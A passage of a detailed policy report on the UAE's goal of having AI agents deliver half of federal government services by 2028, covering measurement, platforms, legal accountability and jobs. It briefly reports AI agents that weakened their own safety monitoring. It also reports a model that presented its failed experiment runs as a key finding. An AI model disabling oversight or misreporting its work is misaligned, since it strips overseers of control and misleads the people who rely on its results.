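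Officials came closest to a definition at a workshop in August. Gulf News reporter Al Hammadi wrote in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that a "self-assessment mechanism" with technical and operational criteria would help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic AI. The article does not list the criteria.

A ministry that applied such a test honestly could not relabel an ordinary chatbot as an agent. But it could pass with one genuine agent and leave the rest of the service unchanged, so the test would not show when a whole service has moved.

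No official account names an independent body to check the count. Each ministry's own team sets its targets and indicators. The minister who heads that team is judged partly on speed of adoption, so has a reason to choose a generous way of counting. The three measures used to judge ministries do not include the share of services they have moved.

In June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each pledged to move 75% of their work to AI agents within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Al Gergawi runs the ministry and Sheikh Mansour chairs the Court, so the two men in charge of the project are asking more of their own staff than of other departments. But the 75% target could involve less change than the government-wide 50% target if the two bodies use a looser definition of work done by agents.

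A new Federal Authority for AI and Data could make the figures more consistent by requiring everyone to count in the same way. Al Bayan reported in September that the authority would answer to the Cabinet and oversee government data, AI and digital services. The figures would still not be independent, because the authority would be checking a programme it helps to run.

The government may already be collecting much of the information it needs. According to the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm, Al Olama in October described a federal "control tower" that records agents' actions and decisions so that employees and other AI systems can audit them. It is meant to catch agents that stray from their assigned work. Its records should also show how many cases agents finish by themselves. Publishing those totals each month would answer much of the question about autonomous decisions.

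### Whether the deadline is still April 2028

When Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan on 23 April 2026, he called two years its "defined timeline" and told ministers he would judge their performance over that period. Counted from the announcement, the two years end on 23 April 2028.

Officials and journalists have since repeated "two years", often without a starting date. In August, Al Hammadi described the target as a transformation "over the next two years". In October, Al Olama said that agents would provide half of federal services within the next two years, according to Emarat Al Youm. Sheikh Hamdan used "within two years" again on 27 November. Taken literally, his wording would move the deadline to late November 2028, seven months after the original date.

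This probably reflects a familiar slogan more than a decision to extend the deadline. The government has not announced a new date, and Gokulan noted in her report on Sheikh Hamdan's post that the target was set in April 2026. It is therefore fair to hold the government to April 2028 unless the Cabinet changes the deadline.

The deadline could still be disputed later. In early September, Al Bayan described the UAE as entering a new phase in which implementation was starting, and a ministry that fell behind could claim that its two years began then. A published schedule would prevent this. Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026) reports that Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council discussed the project's timeframe and stages on 1 July, but the official account of the meeting contains no dates.

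### The 90-day programme

The government's main attempt to get every federal body started was a 90-day programme, announced on 10 June at a workshop for more than 300 people from 50 federal bodies. Each body had to choose one service or operation and take it through exploration, design and "implementation planning" phases.

News reports disagreed about what the 50 federal entities had to deliver by the end of the 90 days. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* said each one must "complete a full agentic AI service launch" in that time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* also said services would launch within that period. But in the official text carried by Sharjah 24, the last phase is about planning. Middle East AI News itself described that phase as producing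 "initial execution plans", which are well short of a working service.

The 90 days ended on 8 September. The next day, Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reported that the council had discussed the results of the project's first phase, which had focused on building skills, assessing government work and setting priorities. Ministries had submitted projects, which the government would launch "in the coming phase".

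The official account does not include the number of bodies that finished on time or a list of the services they chose. The programme seems to have produced mostly plans, as the June text had suggested, and the reports of 50 launches seem to have been too optimistic. Three months is a reasonable time to choose and design a service, and Ranjan would probably have been more worried if 50 bodies had rushed agents into use.

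But the planning used up time. Middle East AI News reported that the September meeting cleared the project to begin implementation, which left a little over 19 months until the deadline. If all 50 bodies each launched one service or operation every 90 days from then on, they would convert 300 in six rounds. That would be at least half of the total only if the federal government had no more than 600 services and operations. The government has not published the total, and if it runs into the thousands, each body will have to convert many at a time.

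### Ajman's licence renewal

The clearest working example since May is Ajman's trade licence renewal, which The National reported on 23 July in *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first*.

The renewal supports Roushdy's view that simple, frequent services are a good place to start, and it shows that an agent can get two departments to work on one request. It does not count toward the federal target because it is an emirate's service.

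Even this small success is hard to classify. The National called the transaction "fully automated" but did not make clear who gives the approval that the system requests. If an official does, Ajman has an AI-assisted service, but if only the business owner does, the system may be deciding on its own to renew the licence.

It is also unclear how Ajman would count converted services. An owner who renews both a lease and a licence makes one request but uses services from two departments, so Ajman could report one converted service or two. The article describes one licence renewal and does not give the number of businesses that have used the system since, or its failure rate. Until Ajman publishes those figures, the renewal is best seen as a successful demonstration.

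### The August workshops and FedAI

Federal officials held two workshops in August on different parts of the project. The one on 9 August covered strategy. Middle East AI News listed seven areas of work, including policymaking, foresight and government performance, and reported that officials had outlined a system for classifying tasks.

This work is especially hard to include in a percentage. On 2 September, for example, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with support from agentic AI and a "Cabinet AI advisor", according to the Dubai Media Office. A Cabinet decision can affect the whole country, but a simple tally of operations might count it the same as booking a meeting room.

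The other August workshop introduced officials to FedAI, the government's shared system for agents. Its "National AI Gateway" gives federal bodies a single secure way to reach different AI tools. Al Hammadi said these bodies could use both commercial models and open-source models that run on infrastructure inside the country.

FedAI could help with several of the problems the analysts described. If one ministry builds an agent that spots missing documents, others could adapt it instead of paying for their own. Sensitive work could also stay on computers the government controls. But the platform can't rewrite a ministry's rules or correct its records, and Ranjan expected that work to take longest.

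The Cabinet approved the launch of FedAI on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period and more than two months after the 90-day programme ended. Ministries had therefore chosen and planned their first projects before they had an approved common platform. Some may now have to adapt designs they made for other systems.

Two days later, Sheikh Hamdan announced FedAI's first 17 partners. They include large companies such as Microsoft and Google Cloud, as well as the UAE-based Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). A choice of suppliers could make ministries less dependent on any one company. The announcement shows that the government can attract large technology companies, which few people doubted, but it is little evidence that a particular ministry is ready to use their products.

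### Mira

Mira, the government assistant unveiled on 23 November, is the most ambitious product announced since the four agents launched. When a resident asks for a service, Mira is meant to work out which government bodies are involved, find the information they already hold and prepare the documents.

Mira will start in March 2027 with a priority group of services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026). The government aims to offer all its services through Mira by the end of 2027, nearly four months before the April 2028 deadline.

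Mira could therefore determine whether the government meets its target, at least on paper. If a service counts as transformed once people can reach it through Mira, the government could report 100% by the end of 2027, even if officials still read and decide every application, as they do with online forms. The subheading of Saseendran's article describes the national target as "50% AI-enabled services", which is almost exactly the looser definition that Roushdy thought achievable.

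That would still help many people. A resident who doesn't read Arabic or English well could save hours if Mira prepared his application correctly. But he might wait just as long for a decision unless the departments behind Mira have changed how they work.

The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, which is a large task. The government plans to expand from a priority group of services to all of them in about ten months, and the less common services are likely to have older systems and more exceptions. Renewing a passport is a simple request, but a resident whose name is spelled differently on his identity card, in his employer's records and in his residency file needs all three corrected, which Mira may not have permission to do.

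### Announcements and measured results

Between June and early December, the government mostly reported workshops, plans and approvals. A project of this size needs such steps, but they are not evidence that agents have improved a service.

| Date (2026) | Event | Level of government | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 90-day programme announced | Federal | Plans for selected services and operations |
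| 23 July | Trade licence renewal reported | Emirate of Ajman | A working service, with no published number of users |
| 9 August | Strategy workshop | Federal | Priorities and a way to classify tasks |
| August | Technology and data workshop | Federal | An introduction to FedAI and a planned test for agentic systems |
| 9 September | Results of the first phase reported | Federal | Proposed projects, with no published list |
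| 14 October | "Control tower" reported | Federal | Records of agents' actions, with no published totals |
| 23 November | Mira unveiled | Federal | A starting date of March 2027 |
| 25 November | Strategy and FedAI approved | Federal | Targets and approval for a shared platform |
| 27 November | First 17 FedAI partners announced | Federal | A group of suppliers |

The figures that accompanied these announcements mostly describe people and companies, such as the number of officials at a workshop. In its September article on the government's progress, Al Bayan cited as evidence Microsoft's figure for AI adoption, which Al Gergawi had also cited in May, and a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that more than 80% of employees in the country regularly used AI tools at work. These figures suggest that residents and officials will be comfortable with the technology, but neither measures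 how much of the government's work agents do.

The government could show much more by publishing a short table of the services it has moved to agents, with each service's starting date, number of cases per month and share of cases that an agent completed without an official. The table could also compare waiting times and corrected mistakes before and after the change. Ministries will need much of this information anyway to show that operations take 50% less time, as the November strategy requires.

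Without such a table, nobody outside the government can currently tell whether it has moved 2% or 20% of its services. The table's absence in December does not mean the project has failed. Ministries may be running agents they have not announced, and those that launched a service in the autumn would have only a few weeks of data.

### Which version of the target looks achievable

The government will probably be able to report by April 2028 that half of its services are AI-assisted. It decides what counts as AI-assisted, its ministers have strong reasons to meet the deadline, and many services need only an agent that checks documents or prepares a file. If connecting a service to Mira is enough for it to count, Mira alone could take the government past 50%.

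Moving half of all transactions to agents by 2028 is harder but possible. The June criteria favour busy services, and Mira will begin with some that many residents use. If agents handle residency and identity documents reliably, they could affect a large share of the government's cases while most less common services stay the same. The main danger is that one of these large services fails its tests, because smaller ones could not easily make up the difference.

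Agents are unlikely to make half of the government's decisions by themselves by 2028. The government has not announced any federal service in which an agent decides applications without an official, and the new law on AI in federal bodies keeps discretionary powers with people. Ministries could still automate many simple renewals. But to reach half of all decisions, they would have less than 17 months to find enough cases that need no judgement, rewrite the rules for those cases and test the agents.

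Mira's launch in March 2027 will be an early test. If residents can renew their residency through it without an official handling the case, and the government publishes how often that happens, the stricter version of the target will look more realistic. If Mira mainly completes forms and passes them to the same employees, the government may still reach 50%, but only by Roushdy's looser definition.

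## Who answers when an agent gets a decision wrong

Supporters and critics of the UAE's plan both asked who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes. In an October column for Al Bayan, Nidal Al Tunaiji asked who would review an algorithm's decision about a person's future and who would answer for it if it was wrong. The federal decree-law on AI, which the Cabinet issued in December, keeps public bodies legally responsible when they use AI systems and requires people to oversee what the systems produce. But it leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and it may not cover tools that only advise officials.

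### A wrong tax bill, step by step

Of the first four agents, the tax auditing agent could probably do the most direct harm to people outside government. Officials have not named the body that uses it, but the Federal Tax Authority is the obvious candidate. On 30 April the finance minister, who chairs the authority's board, told the authority to start preparing for the 50% target, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). The authority's director-general has also said it uses AI for risk assessment, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Federal Tax Authority Harnesses AI to Overhaul Tax Services*, though that work may be separate from the agent launched in May.

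An invented case shows how a mistake could reach a company:

1. A firm that sells kitchen equipment reports sales of 4 million dirhams and pays 5% value added tax on them.
2. The agent compares the firm's return with records from other government systems. One large customer appears there twice, under an Arabic name and an English one, so the agent counts 2 million dirhams of sales a second time.
3. The agent flags the firm for hiding 2 million dirhams of sales, which would mean 100,000 dirhams in unpaid tax.
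4. An official reads the agent's summary, sees two totals that don't match and accepts the flag without opening the invoices.
5. The tax authority bills the firm for 100,000 dirhams and adds a fine.

The firm owes nothing, but an official approved the bill, so the agent did not make the decision autonomously. Human review failed, as it did when Dutch officials reviewed flagged childcare files.

The official may have been short of time rather than lazy. He has six hours a day to get through 60 flags, or six minutes for each. His manager may also be more likely to question a rejected flag than an accepted one. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, argued that institutions must maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust. For this official, that would mean having the invoices and enough time to read them.

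### Who could be responsible

After the April announcement, ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, held a closed-door roundtable on AI agents in government. Participants discussed four parties who might be accountable for what an agent does: the software's developer, the company that connects it to other systems, the government agency and the individual official. Participants did not choose among the four.

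All four could share the blame for the kitchen firm's bill. The developer's model failed to recognise that two spellings referred to one customer. The company that connected the systems passed on the duplicate record. The tax authority deployed the agent without testing it on such records, and set the workload of the official who approved the bill.

Each of them also has an excuse. The developer may have warned the authority to check matching names, and the duplicate may have come from another ministry's records. The Week noted that accountability is harder to determine when an agent acts across several systems, as the UAE wants its agents to do. An agent can also do something that none of these people intended. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two such cases in October 2026, in which its agents treated routine instructions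 as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The firm should not have to find out who was at fault. It needs the bill cancelled, and only the tax authority can do that. The authority can then look for the cause and, if its contract allows, recover the cost from a supplier.

The December law supports this approach because, under it, a federal body that uses AI keeps its legal powers. According to Al Bayan, the law also applies to outside companies and people who carry out government tasks, so a ministry could not avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to run its audits.

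But neither Al Bayan nor Al Amir mentions compensation. If paying the bill made the firm miss its payroll, the refund would not cover that loss. A supplier's share of the cost would depend on its contract.

One UAE court has already held a user of AI responsible for the AI's output. *United Arab Emirates* (2026), an entry in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's AI Justice Atlas, describes a case in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own courts. A law firm had relied on legal authorities that did not exist and appeared to have been invented by AI, and the court ordered it to pay 282,508 dirhams for failing to check them. The same principle would help the kitchen firm, but a federal court might treat a government body differently from a private law firm.

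### What records an appeal would need

The kitchen firm can prove from its own books that it sold 4 million dirhams of equipment. It can't explain why the tax authority believes the figure is 6 million unless it sees the authority's records. A full file would contain:

- the data the agent used, and which government body each record came from
- the version of the agent and the rule that made it flag the firm
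- a log of the agent's steps
- what the official saw, and his reasons for accepting the flag
- the results of any tests on similar records

The firm would probably win the appeal with the data alone, because it would show the same customer twice. The rest would help the authority find other firms with the same problem and stop it from happening again.

Companies already have some of the rights they would need to challenge a wrong decision. The tax information site Fiscal Requirements lists their rights under the 2022 law on tax procedures. The tax authority normally gives ten business days' notice before an audit, though it can act without notice if it suspects evasion. A company can have a tax agent or lawyer represent it and can get copies of the documents that auditors reviewed.

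It is unclear whether an agent's log counts as a document that auditors reviewed. If an official read only the summary, the authority might refuse to hand over the log because the official never reviewed it. The authority could avoid this dispute by attaching the log to every audit file and treating it as part of the evidence.

The authority would have to keep such files for years. Audits and assessments generally had a five-year time limit until January 2026, when the UAE extended it, according to DLA Piper's *UAE Tax Procedures Law changes as per 1 January 2026* (2025). AI companies replace their models much sooner than that. By the time a firm appeals, the authority may have stopped using the version that flagged it, and a newer version might produce a different result from the same data. The authority would need the original log to defend or correct its bill.

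A company that disputes a tax decision first asks the tax authority to reconsider. It can then file an objection with a Tax Disputes Resolution Committee and, in larger cases, go to court. But the first reviewer works for the body that made the decision, and may repeat the first official's mistake if both read the same summary. The review would be much more useful if it started again from the invoices.

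### What analysts asked for

Aben Pagar, head of digital risk consulting at Konexo, told *Computer Weekly* in June that each AI system should have a designated owner ("UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability"). The owner would be responsible for the system's performance, risks and compliance for as long as the government used it.

The official who approves a bill answers for one firm's case, while such an owner would have to notice that the agent was double-counting customers at dozens of firms. Without an owner, each official might correct his own case and never learn that other cases had the same problem.

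Pagar also wanted decisions "influenced by AI" to be explainable and, where necessary, open to challenge. His wording would cover the kitchen firm even though an official made the final decision. He thought Gulf governments had good policies on paper but were still working out how to apply them day to day.

Nasser Ali Khasawneh, who leads the technology practice at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, expected the government to expand its risk-based approach and clarify how its controls should work in practice. Under such an approach, an agent that can lead to a fine needs more thorough checks than one that books meeting rooms. The level of checking depends on how officials classify each tool. They might call a tax flag low-risk because it is only advice, or high-risk because it is the first step toward a penalty.

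Both men work for firms that could earn money from advising on these controls. Their requests are still reasonable, and naming an owner for each system would cost very little.

ORF Middle East reported that the roundtable's participants wanted governments to begin with frequent, low-risk services such as parking, permits and licence renewals, where an official can easily reverse a mistake. They wanted decisions about immigration, welfare and tax to keep strong human review and an accessible appeal. They also asked for logs of every AI-enabled decision, named officials to oversee the most autonomous systems, and independent certification before use. They wanted legislation, including rules that assign liability, in place before large-scale deployment.

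They argued that agencies should monitor agents continuously, not just check their work afterwards, and have a "kill switch" to stop one that behaves unexpectedly. In the tax case, this could mean pausing the agent as soon as several firms reported the same kind of duplicate.

Elizabeth Heyes's account of the roundtable did not name the participants, so it is hard to tell how widely experts share these views. But people who were enthusiastic about the project gave similar advice. Debo Zhang, who runs the phone maker Honor's business in the Gulf, said in *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* (Alzaabi, 2026) that routine administrative tasks "can and should be fully automated", but he wanted a strict human check on high-stakes transactions involving payments, legal rights or sensitive personal data. In the same article, Vasudha Khandeparkar, the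 AI and data expert who had explained the benefits of agents to Aletihad in May, said accountability remained a human responsibility.

### What is binding and what is guidance

When the government announced the 50% target, its rules on AI were mostly voluntary. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists ethics guidelines from 2022 and an AI charter from 2024, neither of which is binding. The ethics guidelines would have helped the kitchen firm if it could have enforced them. Under these guidelines, organisations should be able to trace the main factors behind a significant decision, and there should be investigation and redress when AI causes harm.

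The 2021 data protection law is binding and gives people a right to object to decisions made solely by automated processing, but it excludes government data. It would also be little help if an official had approved the decision, because the processing would no longer be solely automated.

The Cabinet's framework of 18 May goes further in assigning responsibility inside government by making each minister or head of a federal body accountable for the overall change in their organisation. But the Dubai Media Office account does not name an owner for each agent or explain how the public can complain about one.

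In August the national committee for the project issued a guide to designing services with agentic AI. According to Al Bayan, it tells federal bodies to explain the steps to the user and get approval before acting. If a case is unusual or the system fails, the agent should pass the case to a specialist employee with the full details, so the user does not have to start again. Users should also be able to ask questions, correct mistakes and object to the result.

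Mohamed bin Taliah, who leads the project's public services track, said at the guide's launch that the real change was to move the burden of completing a service from the user to the government. That partly addresses Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's complaint that automated systems leave people to correct mistakes themselves. If ministries follow the guide, a resident whose name differs between two databases should reach an employee who can already see the problem.

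But the guide covers people who request a service, and the kitchen firm did not request an audit. There is also no published penalty for a ministry that ignores the guide. The UAE Government portal offers the guide only in Arabic, which makes sense because it is addressed to officials, but this makes it harder for many foreign residents to learn what treatment to expect.

Officials have also made broader statements about human responsibility. At Davos in January, three months before the 50% target, Cabinet secretary-general Maryam Al Hammadi said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). She was speaking about the use of AI in making laws. The principle "human leads, AI enables" comes from the August workshop on government strategy. Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support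 Decision-Making* called it the foremost of several guiding principles. The others were about sharing expertise and avoiding duplicated work.

These statements show what senior officials intend, but a company could not rely on them in an appeal. The decree-law is the first document to make part of that intention a legal duty for every federal body.

| Document | Status | What it offers the kitchen firm |
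|---|---|---|
| Data protection law, 2021 | Binding, but excludes government data | Nothing |
| Tax procedures law, 2022 | Binding | Copies of documents, representation and a right of appeal |
| Ethics guidelines, 2022, and AI charter, 2024 | Guidance | Principles it cannot enforce |
| Cabinet framework of roles, May 2026 | Binding on ministries, as a Cabinet decision | A responsible minister, but no published complaints procedure |
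| Service design guide, August 2026 | Guidance | Little, because it covers requested services |
| "Human leads, AI enables", August 2026 | Principle | Nothing it can enforce |
| Decree-law on AI, December 2026 | Binding, with regulations to follow | Human oversight and notice of AI's role, if the law covers the agent |

### What the December law changes

Under the decree-law, a federal body must assess and classify an AI system's risks before and during its use, and the level of risk helps determine how closely people must oversee the system. Al Bayan reported that the law allows different forms of oversight, unless another law expressly forbids automating the decision.

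The law also requires a federal body to tell a particular person if an AI system had a substantive role in preparing a decision with legal effects for them. The kitchen firm would then know to look for an automated error instead of assuming that an auditor had read its invoices. But the body can take confidentiality and security into account, and the duty as reported is to disclose AI's role, not to explain how it reached its result. The tax authority might reasonably keep its flagging rules secret from people who want to evade tax, but it has much less reason to hide the firm's own sales records from the firm.

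The law protects people's rights to complain, object, appeal and ask for a review where other laws already provide them, but it does not appear to create a new right for everyone affected by AI. The options therefore depend on the type of decision. For example, a company fined over its taxes has an established route to a committee and the courts, but a resident whose permit renewal fails has only the options in the rules for that permit.

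The law's most important limit is that it excludes AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions. This exclusion applies only if the system cannot choose its own course of work or use other tools to carry out procedures.

The law may not cover the tax agent if it receives a prepared file, compares two totals and suggests an audit, even when officials accept nearly all its suggestions. The law should apply if the agent chooses which databases to search, retrieves the records and opens an audit file. The kitchen firm would get the same wrong bill in both cases, but might have a right to learn about AI's role only in the second.

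A tool that only scored applications for risk, as the Dutch childcare model did, could also fall outside the UAE's new law. Excluding a program that summarises meetings makes sense, since it doesn't need a risk assessment for every use. But whether the law covers a tool that helps choose whom to investigate should depend more on the harm it could do to the person than on how independently it acts.

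Official descriptions of the tax agent are too brief to show whether the law's safeguards cover it. The tax authority could remove the doubt by applying them either way.

### Which requests the UAE has met

In principle, the law meets the analysts' requests on human oversight and risk classification. Neither Al Bayan nor Al Amir gives an effective date, and the Cabinet still has to issue the general regulations. Those regulations will cover supervisory responsibility for AI systems, so they could give each agent the named owner that Pagar wanted.

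| Request | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of important decisions | Roundtable, Zhang | Met in law for the systems it covers; the level of review is still to be set |
| Controls based on risk | Pagar, Khasawneh | Met in law; no published risk categories |
| A way to challenge decisions | Pagar, roundtable | Met where an existing law provides an appeal |
| A named owner for each system | Pagar; roundtable for the most autonomous systems | Possible under the promised regulations |
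| Logs of AI-enabled decisions | Roundtable | Promised through the federal "control tower"; no published right to see them |
| Low-risk services first | Roundtable | Only partly followed |
| Rules on who pays for harm | Roundtable | No public answer, apart from a planned law on health AI |
| Independent certification | Roundtable | No public answer |

The UAE's June criteria favour starting with simple procedures that have many users, much as the roundtable advised. But a tax agent was among the first four, and Mira is due to begin with services that include residency. Both choices fit the roundtable's advice on human review if officials properly examine the difficult cases, though mistakes would matter more than if the government had started with parking permits.

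The roundtable also wanted legislation before large-scale deployment. The law came more than six months after the first agents but before Mira's planned launch in March 2027. If the Cabinet issues the regulations by then, most residents will have rules to rely on before they deal with a federal agent directly. Otherwise, ministries will have to decide for themselves how much human review residency applications need.

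An outside body could check the agents' decisions. The new Federal Authority for AI and Data is the most likely candidate, but it is not independent of the project. Its purpose is to boost digital government and streamline services, according to Ata (2026) in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. A complaints body or auditor outside the project would be better placed to investigate a faulty agent.

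## Whether agents will replace civil servants or change their work

The December law requires people to oversee the AI systems it covers, so federal bodies will still need officials, though it is much less certain how many. The National's 29 May feature included two predictions about office work that seem to conflict, but both could come true.

Mark Daley of Western University told The National that "within a year or two" an AI agent will be able to do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse. The National gave the examples of writing emails, filling out forms and working in spreadsheets, and concluded that agents would automate many typical white-collar jobs. Daley also thought a group of agents could prepare a minister's policy brief in perhaps 20 minutes instead of a day.

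Nikhil D'Souza, general manager of the Dubai HR company Nathan & Nathan, expected employers to redesign jobs more often than remove them. He said employees would "supervise, validate and collaborate with AI systems", and skills such as judgement and managing relationships would become more valuable. He worried that organisations would automate situations that call for empathy. Participants in ORF Middle East's roundtable likewise expected officials to become auditors of AI.

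Daley's forecast is about tasks, while D'Souza's is about jobs. For example, a licensing officer might check leases at a computer in the morning and visit shops in the afternoon. Daley's forecast covers only the lease checks. But if an agent takes those over, the ministry has to choose between sending the officer on twice as many visits and employing half as many officers.

### How many people it takes to check an agent

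An office could redesign its jobs as D'Souza expects and still lose most of its staff. Suppose ten officials handle 1,200 permit renewals a week and spend 20 minutes on each. The office introduces an agent that prepares every decision and gets 10% of them wrong. Officials don't know which 120 are wrong, so they check all 1,200 and redo the wrong ones from the start.

| Invented example | Hours of work a week | Full-time officials needed |
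|---|---|---|
| Officials do everything | 400 | 10 |
| Agent prepares cases, officials check each for 15 minutes | 340 | 8.5 |
| Agent prepares cases, officials check each for five minutes | 140 | 3.5 |

The figures in both rows with an agent are calculated as if officials catch every mistake. A five-minute check is unlikely to do that, so the office saves the most staff time where its human review is weakest. An agent that got only 2% of cases wrong would save another 32 hours a week, which is less than one might expect. The office would save far more by checking only a sample of cases, which the December law may allow for low-risk services.

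Vasudha Khandeparkar, the AI and data expert, told Ibrahim that government employees are best placed to catch the gaps and exceptions an AI system misses, because "they know the edge cases". For instance, an experienced residency officer may know that one employer always files its documents under an old company name. An agent that doesn't know this might treat that employer's workers as having no valid job.

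This is a good reason to involve staff in designing and testing agents. Their knowledge is a weaker guarantee once the agents are running, because an officer can't catch a mistake in a case she never sees. Officers also learn about odd cases by handling thousands of ordinary ones. If agents take over the ordinary ones, the next generation of reviewers may not have the knowledge Khandeparkar is counting on unless ministries teach it deliberately.

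### The programme to train 80,000 employees

In his Fox News column, Kurt Knutsson presented training as the UAE's answer to fears of job losses. He added that if the effort struggled, it would show how hard it is to retrain a workforce on that scale. He did not cite any official promise to protect jobs.

The Cabinet approved the programme on 18 May. According to the Dubai Media Office, it divides the 80,000 employees into leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and employees who will train others. Sheikh Mohammed said it would reach everyone from ministers to new recruits. The government also plans a learning platform that uses agentic AI to give each employee a course suited to their job and current skills.

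The government began with the trainers. In early September, Al Bayan reported that the first 250, drawn from 50 federal bodies, had started their course. The government wants 1,000 trainers, all UAE citizens, in four groups of 250. Each group takes 60 hours of training over three months. The course covers how to find uses for agents, build and govern them, and teach colleagues. Microsoft, Presight and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence are among the organisations helping to run it.

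If the four groups train one after another, the last will finish around September 2027, less than eight months before the 50% target is due. Each trainer would then have to teach about 79 colleagues. That is manageable, since a trainer could teach four classes of 20 people for ten hours each, or 40 hours in total. Trainers from the earlier groups can also start sooner, and technology companies will teach some employees directly.

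It is less clear what the other 79,000 employees will learn. The training track aims to turn federal employees into experts in agentic AI, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026). Even the trainers get only the equivalent of a week and a half of full-time study, spread over three months. That is enough to learn to use a tool well, but "expert" overstates the result. The official accounts give neither the training hours planned for the general workforce nor a completion date.

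The government has not published results either. When it announced nine companies as training partners on 27 November, it did not say how many employees had completed a course. The learning platform was still in development, according to Ata. The first group of trainers would have been finishing around then, so it was reasonable to expect some results for them, but too early to expect much about the wider workforce.

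Training is mild evidence against large dismissals soon, because a government planning to dismiss most of its clerks would have little reason to train them first. It is much weaker evidence about staffing in 2030. Employees who learn to build agents will often automate parts of their own jobs, and a ministry with more productive staff can do more work or leave posts empty when people retire. A high completion rate for the training would be consistent with either outcome.

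### Mercer's survey

The only survey figures on employees' attitudes in the Aletihad article come from the consultancy Mercer, whose partner Lisa Lyons Ibrahim also interviewed. In Mercer's *Global Talent Trends 2026* findings for the Middle East:

- 74% of senior executives called redesigning work with AI and automation the leading "people priority" for return on investment.
- 64% of employees said they would give up a 10% pay rise for the chance to build AI and digital skills.
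- 80% of employees trusted their organisation to teach them the skills they would need if their roles evolved.

Ibrahim gives no sample size and does not say how many respondents worked in the UAE or for a government. The 64% figure is about employees forgoing a pay rise, which is easier to offer in a survey than a pay cut. The 80% figure is about roles that evolve, so it doesn't show how people would feel if their roles disappeared. Executives who want a return from redesigning work might get it by retraining people or by employing fewer of them.

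The figures make it plausible that many federal employees will welcome the courses, even though they come from a firm that sells advice on such changes. They don't help predict how many of those employees the government will need.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Daley made his forecast in late May 2026, so its deadline falls between May 2027 and May 2028. By November, agents could do a good deal of office work, but not "any task".

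*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch marked each result against the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to a model. The two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

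A score of 65% did not mean the models could replace 65% of the staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A government agent making a similar mistake might fail to open an employer's file and then report that the employer had filed nothing.

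Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, and most permit applications are easier to define than Epoch's research. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Federal offices may also hand over tasks that agents do reliably, one at a time, while the jobs around those tasks continue.

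Other tests are closer to the keyboard-and-mouse work Daley described. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could fill out online forms and update customer records, and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It took about 40 minutes per task. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include tasks that take bankers, corporate lawyers and consultants several hours, the best agent scored 75.5%. These results are impressive, but a ministry could not leave residents' applications to an agent that got a quarter of them wrong.

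The fastest improvement has been on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as a professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* put the leading model, Fable 5, at 16.1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

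Hinchcliffe cautions that the 41.3% score does not mean AI could remove that share of the world's jobs. The projects include architecture, animation and audio work, which have little in common with checking a visa application, so the speed of the change matters more here than the score.

That speed also makes slower forecasts look doubtful. In April, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by MIT researchers that most models would complete 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029, but only to a minimally sufficient standard. The researchers thought widespread automation could still be some way off in fields that tolerate few errors. They had found that success rates rose by up to 11 percentage points a year, whereas the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers a different kind of work, rose by 25 points between July and November.

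Few of these tests cover government offices. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new test of valuable work that leaves out government to concentrate on the fields where the most advanced models will matter most. The best evidence for the UAE would be how its agents perform on its own cases, but it has not published those results.

Daley will probably be right about most routine computer work by 2028, but "any task" is a much stronger claim. Models still fall short on the work that D'Souza and Khandeparkar expect officials to do, such as noticing that a surprising result is a mistake.

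### What employers do with capable agents

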